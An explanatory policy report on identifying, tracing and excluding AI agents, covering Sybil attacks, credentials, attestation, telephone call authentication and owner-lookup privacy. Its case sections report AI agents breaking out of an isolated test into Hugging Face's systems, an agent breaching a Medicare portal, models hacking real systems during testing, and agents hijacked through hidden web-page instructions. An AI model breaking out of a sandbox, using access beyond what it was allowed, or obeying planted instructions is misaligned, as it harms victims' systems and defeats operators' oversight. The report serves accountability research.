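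Douceur points out that a computer on a peer-to-peer network can identify strangers only by the messages they send. A stranger can make a new identity by generating a new pair of keys, which takes very little computation. Without a trusted authority to certify identities, the computer has to test newcomers itself or rely on those it has already accepted to vouch for them.

To test newcomers itself, it can set each one a task that uses up a lot of computing power, on the theory that one machine couldn't do the work of many. This has two weaknesses:

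- The task must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can therefore pass as 1,000 participants.
- The computer must test everyone at the same moment. If the task takes a minute and newcomers can take it at any time, one ordinary machine can pass as 1,440 participants in a day, and there is no limit to the total.

Having existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a network admits anyone whom three members vouch for, an attacker who gets three fake identities admitted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak machine can succeed if honest members test identities at different times. In a network with 900 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of three and end up with 300 identities, each vouched for by three honest members.

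Douceur concluded that large networks can't realistically prevent such attacks without a central authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification by an authority or described the problem without solving it. The rest used nine other strategies. Douceur's result assumes that participants have no physical contact and no outside knowledge of each other. A registry that checks passports falls outside those assumptions because it is the trusted authority.

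The argument implies that a registry of AI agents open to anyone can't limit what one person does. Suppose a website lets each registered agent post 20 reviews a day. A fraudster who registers 5,000 agents can post 100,000 a day, and banning one agent prevents only 20 of them. A fee would help a little. At the $5 the FAA charges to register a drone, 5,000 registrations would cost $25,000, which might deter a spammer but not someone who expected to steal more.

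Checking the principal's identity works better. The fraudster can still register 5,000 agents, but all the identifiers lead to the same person, and the registry can count how many that person holds. Having many identifiers doesn't hinder tracing if each one leads to a real person. Websites would need the registry's help to apply a limit per person, especially with pseudonymous identifiers, because the 5,000 numbers would look unrelated. The registry could confirm that two agents had the same principal without naming the principal.

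Several competing registries would have to share a list of registrants, or a person could reach the limit at one and register more agents at the next. Estonia's draft limit of one agent per person is easier to enforce because the state already gives each resident a single identification code.

### Credentials that expire

Giving each instance its own credential that expires quickly can limit the damage from theft. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends replacing permanent passwords and keys with short-lived credentials that a system renews automatically and ties to one task or session. A thief who copies a five-minute credential can use it for at most five minutes. That is about eight requests at the usual rate of 100 an hour, though a thief could send them faster.

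Shorter lifetimes mean more work for whoever issues the credentials. For 10,000 instances running around the clock:

| | Renewed every hour | Renewed every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials issued per day | 240,000 | 2,880,000 |
| Credentials issued per second | About 3 | About 33 |
| Instances without a valid credential after a ten-minute outage at the issuer | About 1,667 | 10,000 |

A modern server can issue 33 credentials a second. Reliability is the greater worry, because a short outage at the issuer stops every instance. If instances renew hourly at evenly spread times, the same outage affects only one in six.

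The issuer also has to keep a record of which credential went to which instance. Otherwise, a victim who comes forward two months later will have a genuine number that no one can trace. For the five-minute system, 90 days of records would be about 259 million entries.

If a company kept 10,000 agents running and replaced each one every 20 milliseconds, giving every agent its own credential would require 500,000 new credentials a second. For agents this short-lived, it would be more practical for a longer-lived parent agent to hold the credential and keep a log of the agents it created.

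Expiry also protects less against a thief who controls a running instance than against one who has only copied a credential. The hijacked instance will keep renewing its credential automatically until someone notices and tells the issuer to stop. The five-minute limit therefore starts only when the company discovers the theft, possibly weeks later. The company can still stop that one instance without warning every website, because its last credential soon expires.

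### Keys that cannot leave a chip

A deployer can make an agent's private key harder to copy by keeping it in a security chip. The chip signs messages for the agent but never reveals the key, so a thief who copies the agent's files to another computer can't sign messages with it.

Drake's draft registry system, an individual submission to the IETF, also uses such chips to limit Sybil attacks. At its two highest levels of assurance, each identity needs its own physical chip or security token, certified by the manufacturer, and no chip can ever support a second identity. A fraudster who wants 5,000 identities at these levels needs 5,000 devices. This partly restores what makes car registration work, since each new identity again costs money and takes up space.

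Lower levels cover protected keys in cloud systems and ordinary keys stored in software. These levels don't guarantee the same scarcity as physical chips, because a cloud company can create any number of virtual chips. Many agents run in rented data centres, so their deployers may have no physical chip to register.

A chip identifies the machine or token it belongs to, not the program that asked for a signature. If 100 of the shopping company's instances share a server, they may all use the same chip. Drake's draft acknowledges that malicious software on the right machine could use the key and act as the agent, and it does not treat every running instance as a separate identity. If the company's 10,000 instances ran on 100 servers, each with its own chip, the company could respond to a theft by disabling one chip's key. That would stop 99 honest instances instead of 9,999, but the log would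 still not show which of the 100 was stolen.

Drake's draft also bars anyone who runs the system from cancelling or erasing an identity. This rule protects people from a registry that abuses its power, and keeps the historical record intact for investigators. The holder of an active key can disable another of the agent's keys or permanently retire the identity. But if a thief steals an agent's only security token, the owner can't disable it and the registry may not do so for them. Websites could still refuse to deal with the agent. By contrast, the authorities can withdraw a car's registration number without the owner's consent.

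Owners can register a second token as a backup and use it to disable a stolen one. A thief could try to disable the backup first, so the draft includes an optional hold that delays such changes until the agent's registrar, the company that enrolled it, approves them.

Hardware still requires trust in somebody. Douceur had already noted that keys built into devices rely on an agency to vouch for the devices. In Drake's system, a dishonest registrar could pass off software keys as chips by inventing chip identification codes. Checking the central list would reveal duplicate codes but not invented ones.

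The system is at an early stage. In the May 2026 version, Drake described the identities as hardware-anchored and cited large-scale Sybil attacks as a reason to introduce them. By October a trial registrar was running, along with an email service and a chat platform that accept its credentials. Drake operates all three, so there is little sign yet that anyone else wants to use the system. Drake had tested the latest chip enrolment procedure on only four chips.

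### Checking which program is running

Remote attestation is a way for a computer to prove to an outsider which program it is running. It typically works like this:

1. The outsider sends the computer a random number, so that the computer can't reuse an old answer.
2. Protected hardware calculates a short code from the program's files. Changing even one character of the program would produce a different code.
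3. The hardware signs the code and the random number with a key that never leaves it.
4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the code with a list of approved programs.

For an AI agent, the files could include the model weights and the standing instructions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* requires both to be checkable, since the agent's behaviour depends on them. If a deployer secretly switched to a cheaper model, the code would change and the check would fail.

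The check is less useful against theft. All 10,000 instances of the shopping agent run the same program and therefore produce the same code. A stolen instance produces it too, if the thief hasn't altered the files. The signature may show that the program is on an unfamiliar machine, but only if someone keeps a list of the machines the company uses.

Attestation also misses changes in an agent's behaviour that don't alter its program. If an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and starts working for an attacker, its files still match the approved list. Kirste and Fendt list this kind of hijacking as a threat because the agent's credentials remain valid throughout. They compared 14 existing systems and found that those best at describing an agent's identity couldn't enforce limits on its behaviour, while those that enforced limits weren't designed for agents.

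Many deployers also don't run the model on their own computers, but send each request to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The deployer's hardware can be used to verify the software around the model, but only the company running the model can vouch for the model itself. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, switched between several such companies, so a complete check would have required all of them to cooperate.

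### Recording an agent's descent

A record of descent lists the agents from which a new agent was made. Suppose someone forks a bank's agent, A, to create B, and a retailer later merges B with its own agent, C, to create D. D gets a new identifier that links to B and C, and B's record links to A. If someone finds that A's instructions contain a flaw that leaks customers' data, the bank can follow the links forward and warn the owners of B and D. If D leaks data first, an investigator can follow them back and find out where the flaw came from.

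*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* describes such a record as a signed sequence of releases. The signatures prevent someone from inserting a false ancestor later, for instance to shift the blame for a fault, but they don't determine who pays for the harm. The retailer chose to run D, so the victim should be able to claim against the retailer first, and the retailer could then use the record to claim against the bank.

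A record of descent includes only the forks that somebody declares, so if someone copies an agent's files and tells nobody, the copy has no entry. If they also copied the key, outsiders will mistake the copy for its parent. These records are therefore most useful for finding faults in agents whose owners cooperate, much as a VIN helps a mechanic check for a recall.

### Numbering the principal instead

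A registry can avoid most of these problems by giving the number to the person or company that the agents work for. The number then stays the same however often the agents are copied, forked or merged, because the principal stays the same. US recreational drone flyers already have numbers that are assigned to the flyer rather than to each drone. Beyer (2026) argues for this approach in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, a draft submitted to the IETF. Beyer writes that existing systems check the software but keep no lasting link to the human who authorised it.

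A number that identifies only the principal leaves out useful detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what an identity record should contain, including the instance, its operator, the human or process that authorised it, the tools it could use and how long its permission lasted. The principal's number supplies one of these. If all the principal's agents also share a key and a thief takes one of the agents, the principal has the same problem as the shopping company. According to Forkast's *What is agent identity*, NIST wanted companies to identify their agents and stop running them anonymously under shared credentials, a position it set out in a February 2026 concept paper.

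Arbel and colleagues call the link to a human principal "thin" identity and argue that it isn't enough. In their example, a user accepts an app's offer to speed up their home internet connection. The app's agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Months later the FBI arrives, because the agents have been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody recognises the one agent named in the logs, and some of the others no longer exist. It isn't clear whom the unrecognised agent was working for, so even thin identity can be hard to establish. Finding the right person might also do little to prevent similar harm, because people often can't predict or monitor everything their agents do.

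They conclude that the law also needs "thick" identity, which sorts agents into lasting units with consistent goals so that penalties can influence the agents themselves. They would do this through companies that AI agents run and humans own. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, and the agents in charge would guard the certificate because without it they could lose the money and computing power they need. This avoids counting copies, but the certificate is another secret that can be stolen, and the proposal assumes that agents will look after a company's assets as a self-interested manager would. Finding someone to compensate a victim doesn't depend on that assumption and requires only thin identity.

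A registry can number both principals and instances. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes identities attached to a service, to a user's session and to each instance, and a company could use them together. The shopping company could register once, under its own name, and keep its main key in a security chip. It would use that key to issue a separate one-hour credential to each of its 10,000 instances and record which user each was serving. Websites would see the company's number and an instance number. If a thief took one instance, a complaint would include its number, and the company could refuse to renew its credential while the other 9,999 kept working. The arrangement would fail if the thief gained control of the system that issues the credentials, since they could then create any number of genuine-looking instances.

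## Can AI agents without an identifier be traced or kept out?

Giving every instance its own credential works only if the deployer wants its agents to be traceable. Criminals don't, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run an agent without an identifier. A well-meaning company may also have agents doing things it doesn't know about.

Cars can also lack identifiers, but police can often notice and stop a car without a plate, because drivers need public roads and almost every car there has one. Catching unidentified agents in the same way would require someone to monitor a place that agents can't avoid and where missing identifiers are unusual.

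### How many agents identify themselves

AI agents on the web normally lack an identifier. Only seven of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined gave websites stable details to check. Some developers advertise their agents' ability to blend in. Browser Use, for example, says its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". For 16 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement about how the agent behaves on websites, such as whether it obeys robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone.

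An agent can also look like a person without anyone intending to deceive. Every browser sends websites a short description of itself, called a user agent string. Wang and colleagues point out that many browsing agents run on Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome, so they send the same generic description as a person's browser.

The program that visits a website may not belong to the company whose AI uses the page. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) planted distinctive text on websites and looked for it in chatbots' answers to find out which visitors had collected it. Microsoft's Copilot got the text through Bingbot, a declared Microsoft crawler. Claude got it through Bravebot, which another company runs, and some chatbots got it through visitors with generic names.

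Cloudflare's data don't measure how many agents hide. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for AI training, and that crawlers with several purposes accounted for more than 36% of activity. These figures cover only crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, so they leave out any agent that passed as a person.

Websites may be able to recognise some of these agents by their fingerprints, which are small differences in how they browse or how their software is set up. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) offers a framework for attributing web agents this way. But even a perfect fingerprint would normally identify only the product, not the person using it.

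### Tracing the Hugging Face breach

The victim of an attack can learn a lot about it without discovering who is behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure. Using AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face reconstructed in hours what the agents had done and which credentials they had touched. But it didn't know which model they ran on, or whether a company was hosting the model or the attacker had downloaded the weights. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

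The agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI didn't know that either. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the connection:

- **17 July:** OpenAI, which was a customer of Hugging Face, got in touch to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its models during a cybersecurity test. Nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face.
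- **20 July:** OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own breach, so the companies were probably investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face then added two more links from its records: the network name of an OpenAI server and an account at another company. OpenAI had also found that account in its investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

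An identifier would have helped at the beginning of this trace. If the agents' requests had carried a code registered to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted the company as soon as it detected the intrusion, and OpenAI could have stopped the test several days earlier. The later steps would have been easy, since OpenAI is a well-known company under the jurisdiction of US courts.

However, OpenAI had no reason to give these agents an identifier for use on the internet, because they were supposed to stay inside an isolated test. They would have had one only if OpenAI's systems automatically attached it to all traffic leaving its network. Agents that could break into another company's servers might also have found a way to remove it.

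The server name in Hugging Face's records was a kind of accidental identifier that might eventually have led investigators to OpenAI. But Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The trace succeeded after four days because OpenAI investigated its own alert, contacted Hugging Face and admitted what it had found, which a criminal with the same stolen credentials would not have done.

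The case also raises doubts about relying on operators to notice what their agents are doing. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, argues that if OpenAI was fully unaware, it may not be able to monitor its agents responsibly.

### The Medicare portal

In another case, the victim apparently didn't know there had been a breach to trace. At about 4am on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

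| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a security flaw | 88 |

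OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The Australian prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

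An identifier in the portal's log would probably have made little difference, because nobody was looking for an intruder. A duty to report breaches quickly would have helped more. If OpenAI had been required to notify the victim within three days of recording the incident, Services Australia would have received the email by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or the agency, could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

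Anthropic and Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These cases are public because the companies disclosed them, and nobody can tell how many other companies have not checked their records, or have checked and kept quiet.

### What ordinary records reveal

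Agents without an identifier still leave traces, because they use computers, accounts and money that belong to somebody. An investigator who can get court orders may be able to follow these traces from one company to the next.

| Record | What it can reveal | Why the trail may end there |
|---|---|---|
| Website's server log | When the agent visited, what it requested and from which network address | The address belongs to a hijacked computer or a service that hides its users |
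| Platform account | Contact details, login history and other activity | The details are false or the login is stolen |
| Cloud or AI company's billing records | Who paid for the computing or the model | The card is stolen, or the agent runs on its owner's own computer |
| Bank or card records | The account holder's name | Someone else opened the account for the criminal |
| Deployer's logs | The agent's instructions and actions, and the user's account | The deployer has deleted them or is the culprit |

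Suppose an agent sends a small business hundreds of fake orders. The server log contains a network address that belongs to a cloud company. The cloud company's records lead to a customer who paid by card, and the bank that issued the card has checked the customer's passport. An investigator can now name the customer, even though the agent had no identifier. This process can take weeks and several court orders, and it works only while every company still has its records.

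The same method might have worked for MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Any AI company that charged the operator for a model would have had a billing account for them, and GitHub had records of the agent's account. Shambaugh could not look these up himself. Records like these are much more useful to the police, or to someone who can afford a lawyer, than to a victim acting alone.

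An agent that runs on downloaded weights is harder to trace, because no AI company logs its actions or bills anyone for the model. This is partly why it mattered that Hugging Face could not tell whether the model behind its breach was hosted. Running a downloaded model still takes a powerful computer. Renting one creates billing records, but an operator who owns the computer may be traceable only through its internet connection.

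### Turning agents away

Services that AI agents can't easily do without are the closest equivalent to the roads where cars must show licence plates. Under Hadfield and colleagues' proposal, agents might have to show an identifier and supply further information before opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. Large platforms could also refuse agents from unregistered providers, as the US AI AGENT Act would let them do for their special interfaces.

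Police can spot a car without a licence plate, but a service may not be able to tell an agent without an identifier from a human customer. Services can therefore refuse such agents most reliably where everyone has to prove who they are. A bank that checks every new customer's identity doesn't need to work out whether a person or an agent filled in the form. If a forum lets people post anonymously, an agent can post there too by pretending to be a person.

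Each of these services also has alternatives. A cloud company can refuse to rent chips to a stranger, but it can't stop the stranger from buying them. Nor could a cloud company have prevented the Hugging Face attack by refusing to rent chips, because the agents ran in OpenAI's own research environment.

Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict rules for bank payments could push agents towards cryptocurrencies. Anyone can start using a cryptocurrency, payments are irreversible, and no built-in check establishes who owns a wallet. The researchers suggest that AI companies could train agents not to use cryptocurrencies unless a human explicitly tells them to. This might restrain an agent acting without its deployer's knowledge, but it would do little against a criminal, who could give the instruction or retrain a downloaded model to ignore the restriction.

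### Refusing agents that give their names

Many websites already refuse agents, but mainly those that identify themselves. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared how the 10,000 most popular websites responded to requests sent as an ordinary Chrome browser and as ChatGPT-User, the name under which ChatGPT fetches pages. The requests differed only in the user agent string. ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74% of the sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%.

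Sites refused agents using various AI names 18% to 28% of the time, but refused an unknown bot only 5.7% of the time and a Firefox browser 0.5% of the time. Most refusals disappeared if the agent claimed to be a browser. This gives operators a reason to disguise their agents, just as drivers would have a reason to remove their plates if police stopped mainly cars that had them.

Agents that could prove who they were got much better results. Chen and colleagues also requested pages through Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses network addresses that Anthropic has published. It received 77% of the pages that their own program had been denied when using the same name. An honest operator therefore has good reason to want an identifier that websites can check, whether through published addresses or a signature such as Web Bot Auth, since an unverified name can be worse than no name.

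A few intermediaries that handle traffic for many websites were responsible for most of the refusals. This gives them some of the power of a road patrol. Cloudflare, for example, announced that from 15 September 2026 its default settings for new customers would treat search, agent use and AI training separately (FutureCIO, 2026). Softprom's *Cloudflare Empowers the Agentic Internet*, a distributor's summary, explains that the new defaults allow search but block training and agent use on pages with advertisements. The defaults would not affect an agent that Cloudflare mistakes for a person.

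### What happened with telephone calls

Robocallers can use software to make thousands of calls an hour and make each appear to come from a local number or a bank. To identify such calls, US phone companies now use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which checks whether a caller has the right to use the number shown on the recipient's screen.

FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice from the US telecoms regulator, explains how the system works. The company that puts a call on the network attaches a signed message containing the caller's number, the company's own name and a grade. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam. The grade, or attestation level, shows how much the signing company claims to know:

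| Level | What the company claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified their right to use the number | A clinic calls from a number its phone company gave it |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified their right to use the number | The clinic uses one company to make a call and shows a number from another |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | A US company passes on a call from abroad |

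None of these levels means the caller is honest. The FCC acknowledged in an earlier notice that the system can help people learn whether a number is false, but that it often doesn't tell them who is calling.

After about five years, a large share of calls still have no signature. In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with one, the highest share so far, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its figures come from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. The share of calls with an A grade rose from 30.1% in December 2025 (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*) to 33.8% in August 2026.

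The gap exists partly because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks, and some companies still use older equipment. TNS (2025), another company that sells robocall protection, found that 84% of calls among the largest US carriers had signatures in the first half of 2025, and that robocallers were exploiting smaller carriers that had not fully upgraded.

A call's grade is some guide to whether it is a robocall. TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-grade calls in August as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B-grade calls and 7.8% of C-grade calls. But some phone companies give good grades to bad callers. Among the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls, 71% of signed calls had an A grade.

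The FCC's notice contains more evidence of misuse. The American Bankers Association studied 12,900 calls that illegally showed the numbers of large banks, shops and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B grade. Lingo Telecom gave an A grade to 3,978 calls that used a fake recording of President Biden's voice. It had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

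The signing companies have a conflict of interest because they earn money from the callers they are supposed to check. Supervision has also been weak. As far as the FCC knows, the system's oversight body has never suspended or removed any organisation that issues signing certificates. In May 2026, the FCC proposed stricter rules for awarding grades and for cutting off phone companies that enable illegal calls.

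The number of robocalls Americans receive barely changed over the five years to 2025, staying between 50 billion and 55 billion a year, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. It fell from 52.8 billion in 2024 to 52.5 billion in 2025. The monthly total reached a one-year high of 4.35 billion in July 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026).

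These totals are a crude measure of success. Only about half of the calls in July were telemarketing or suspected scams, and a robocaller who uses a genuine number can pass the STIR/SHAKEN check. There might also have been more robocalls without the system. But the figures are little evidence that adding signatures to a communications network will, by itself, drive out people who misuse it.

The experience with phone calls suggests two difficulties in tracing AI agents or keeping them out. First, phone companies can't refuse every unsigned call as long as many honest callers have no signature. Refusing them all in August would have blocked about 45% of calls, including many from doctors and relatives. Second, if registries earn a fee for each agent, some may check their customers as poorly as Lingo did.

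The telephone system does have one rule worth copying, under which phone companies may accept calls only from other phone companies whose plans for preventing robocalls are on file in an FCC database. The FCC can therefore put pressure on the companies that connect calls instead of judging billions of callers one at a time. A similar rule could require cloud providers or agent registries to check their customers, and let other companies refuse traffic from those that don't.

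This would be harder to enforce on the internet, which has no single regulator and no fixed list of companies that all agents must go through. Companies that carry internet traffic also may not know which of it comes from agents, whereas phone companies know when they are handling a call.

### The cost to people who have done nothing wrong

Refusing every agent without an identifier would also affect people who have good reasons not to identify themselves. A woman looking for help with a violent partner may not want her name attached to a search. If a website can't distinguish people from agents, it might ask her to prove that she isn't an agent. Hadfield and colleagues recognise this kind of friction as a drawback of identity systems.

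A system can also harm honest users by wrongly treating them as suspicious. Convo, whose sign-language interpreters relay phone calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might receive C grades. Phone companies could then block the calls or mark them as spam.

Small operators face a similar problem. Website owners recognise Anthropic's published addresses, but they may never have heard of a student who runs a research agent from a flat. If they admit only agents from companies they already know, a new company may struggle to earn a reputation, even if its agents sign their requests.

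Refusals also make honest agents less useful. Chen and colleagues found that in most cases, being refused a page changed what an agent told its user. For example, a person who asks an agent to compare health insurers could get a worse answer because some insurers' websites had blocked the agent.

Hadfield and colleagues favour asking for more identification as the possible harm increases. An agent could read a public page without an identifier, but it would need a pseudonymous one to message strangers and would have to reveal its principal before moving a large sum of money. The student could run a small research agent without registering, and the woman could search without giving her name.

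Small actions can add up. If a shop requires an identifier for orders over $1,000, an agent can place 50 orders for $900 and spend $45,000 without showing one. To prevent this, the shop would need to track the total for each card or account, but a fraudster with 50 stolen cards could still get around the limit.

Some serious harm also starts with an action that looks trivial. MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh in a blog post, and most schemes that base identification requirements on the stakes would not cover that. Requiring identification for every blog post would make Shambaugh's attacker easier to find, but would also expose many anonymous writers. US drone rules accept a similar gap by exempting light recreational drones, even though a pilot could use one to spy on a neighbour.

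## Who should be able to look up the owner?

An identifier can expose an anonymous writer or help a victim, depending on who can use it to find the owner's name. In the US, a stranger can usually look up an aircraft's owner but not a drone's, and can look up a car's owner only for a reason listed in federal law.

### Driver records

In 1989 a stalker shot and killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at the door of her Los Angeles home. A private investigator had got her address for him from California's motor vehicle department. The murder led to the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994. Some commenters on the FAA's Remote ID proposal cited the Act in asking for similar protection for drone pilots.

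The U.S. Driver's Privacy Protection Act forbids state motor vehicle departments to release personal information from their records, with 14 exceptions. Government agencies can use the records in their work, and insurers can use them to investigate claims. Anyone can use them in connection with a court case, including for "investigation in anticipation of litigation". A cyclist who has the plate number of the car that hit them can therefore ask for the owner's name without first going to a judge. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers can't use this exception to look for new clients.

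These exceptions depend on people being honest about their reasons. Lying to get a record is illegal, but a clerk can't easily tell whether someone is preparing a lawsuit or looking for a former partner. Licensed private investigators can still get records for any of the permitted purposes, so a stalker could still get an address the way Schaeffer's did, though less easily. Most recipients who pass the information on must record who received it and why, and keep that record for five years. These records could help police after an attack but wouldn't prevent one.

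Congress has since made the Act stricter. States could at first release drivers' details to marketers if drivers had a chance to object, but they now need each driver's permission, according to *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)*, a guide by the privacy group EPIC.

### How aircraft owners hide

The US aircraft register was open long before anyone could follow a plane on a website. Together, the two reveal much more than either does alone. FLYING's *FAA to Restrict Access to Aircraft Registration Database* reports that people have combined them to identify owners and send them anonymous threats. Owners now have several ways to hide, each with gaps:

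| Method | What it hides | What it leaves visible |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD) | Flights on websites that use the FAA's data | Flights on sites that rely only on volunteers' receivers |
| Temporary transponder address | The link between a broadcast and the register | Flight patterns, and the permanent address on trips abroad |
| Withholding on request | The owner's name and address on FAA websites | Copies of the register that people downloaded earlier |
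| Owning through a company | The owner's name | The company's name |

If a website breaks the LADD rules, the FAA can cut it off only from the FAA's own data. *Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD)*, by the business aviation group NBAA, acknowledges that other sources can still pick up an aircraft's address directly from its broadcasts. LADD can even draw attention to an aircraft, because anyone can compare a site that follows the rules with one that doesn't and see which planes are missing from the first.

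The temporary address replaces the permanent 24-bit one in the aircraft's broadcasts. The FAA's *ADS-B Privacy* explains that the owner applies for an address, programs it into the transponder and proves on a flight that it works. The owner must also use a call sign from an approved company, so that the FAA can still identify the aircraft for the police or the armed forces. Owners can ask for a new address after 20 days, and must switch back to the permanent one before leaving US-managed airspace.

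In *Flying in Private Mode*, Michel and Strohmeier found 16 aircraft using temporary addresses between January and May 2020 and worked out the true registration of every one. Some had kept their old call signs, and the researchers identified the rest from their flight patterns. For example, if an aircraft with an unlisted address takes off from a small airport where only one plane was parked, it is probably that plane.

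A new address hides an aircraft better if many others at the same airport are changing theirs too. Michel and Strohmeier simulated aircraft that flew at random between 100 airports and changed address every 28 days. After 150 days, an observer could still follow 88% of a fleet of 50 aircraft, but only 15% of a fleet of 200 and 1.5% of a fleet of 500. Real aircraft would be easier to follow because they tend to repeat the same routes. Changing address before every flight worked far better, leaving an observer able to follow less than 1% of a fleet of 100 after 42 days.

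Section 803 of the FAA's 2024 reauthorisation gave private aircraft owners more protection by requiring the agency to withhold their personal information from "broad dissemination or display" if they ask (quoted in The War Zone's *Congress Has Made Fully Obscuring Aircraft Ownership Information A Reality*). The FAA began taking requests in March 2025 (FAA, 2025). *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency has also considered removing owners' details without waiting for them to ask.

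Four aviation groups want the FAA to release owners' details only when needed for the register's own purposes. Their letter, AOPA's *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2026), argues that the law forces owners to hand over their names and addresses, so the government shouldn't let others use them for unrelated purposes. The groups also mention flights that carry medical patients and aid workers. Some owners also have a financial motive, because airports can use the same data to bill them for landing. An AOPA official quoted by Ryan says unfettered access for purposes like this "just crosses the line".

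In *Thoughts on FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and Data Privacy*, Sweeney, who became known for posting the movements of Elon Musk's jet, expects people to keep identifying aircraft from flight patterns and other data. Sweeney also argues that answering a freedom of information request isn't "broad dissemination". If so, someone who asks the FAA for a particular record might still get it.

Police also have one less way to find out who is behind a shell company. In August 2026 the Treasury finalized its exemption of US companies, including those that own aircraft, from reporting their owners (Ryan, 2026, *Treasury Ends Reporting Requirement For U.S. Aircraft LLCs*).

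### What open aircraft data can reveal

Volunteers use flight data to track US deportation flights. Immigration and Customs Enforcement rarely announces these flights, and the tracking helps families find out where relatives have gone (The Copper Courier, 2025). Monitors said airlines had started using dummy call signs and blocking the planes' registration numbers from tracking websites. La Resistencia, an immigrant rights group, found that 40 of the 94 aircraft it was following had been blocked (Clarke, *Airlines Look To Obscure Deportation Flights*). The monitors now share information with other groups and use a site that collects the planes' broadcasts directly.

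In 2026, members of Congress asked how ICE's air operation uses LADD. In their letter, published by Rep. Moulton's office, they called it unacceptable that the public had to piece together basic facts about government flights. One signatory, Jasmine Crockett, has introduced a bill that would require the release of data on immigration enforcement flights within 72 hours of take-off, according to FedScoop.

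These flights are the best argument for open records. The volunteers would probably not have got a court order, because a judge normally wants evidence of a specific wrong and they were still trying to find out what was happening. The same is true of the Baltimore resident who asked who was circling the city in 2015. Releasing names only after harm is proven would protect private owners from harassment, but it would also stop the public from discovering some harms.

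### The court case over Remote ID

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owns the drone shop RaceDayQuads, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to cancel the entire Remote ID rule. He argued that making pilots broadcast their position amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the government generally needs a warrant to intrude where people can reasonably expect privacy. The broadcast could reveal the position of even a pilot flying low behind the fence of a private garden.

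The court rejected the challenge in July 2022. Because Brennan wanted the whole rule cancelled, he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every situation, and the court thought most drone flights were plainly public. Judge Pillard, in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), found it "hard to see what could be private" about flying a drone outdoors. The opinion gives three reasons why the rule didn't authorise unlawful surveillance:

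- **It requires equipment, not monitoring.** Fitting a device that could be used for tracking is not in itself a search.
- **Flights are short and the signal is local.** The average recreational pilot flew seven times a month, for about 94 minutes in total, and Brennan put the signal's range at about a mile. In earlier cases that the Supreme Court had found unconstitutional, police had tracked a car for 28 days or obtained days of a phone's location records. The FAA also had no plans to store the broadcasts.
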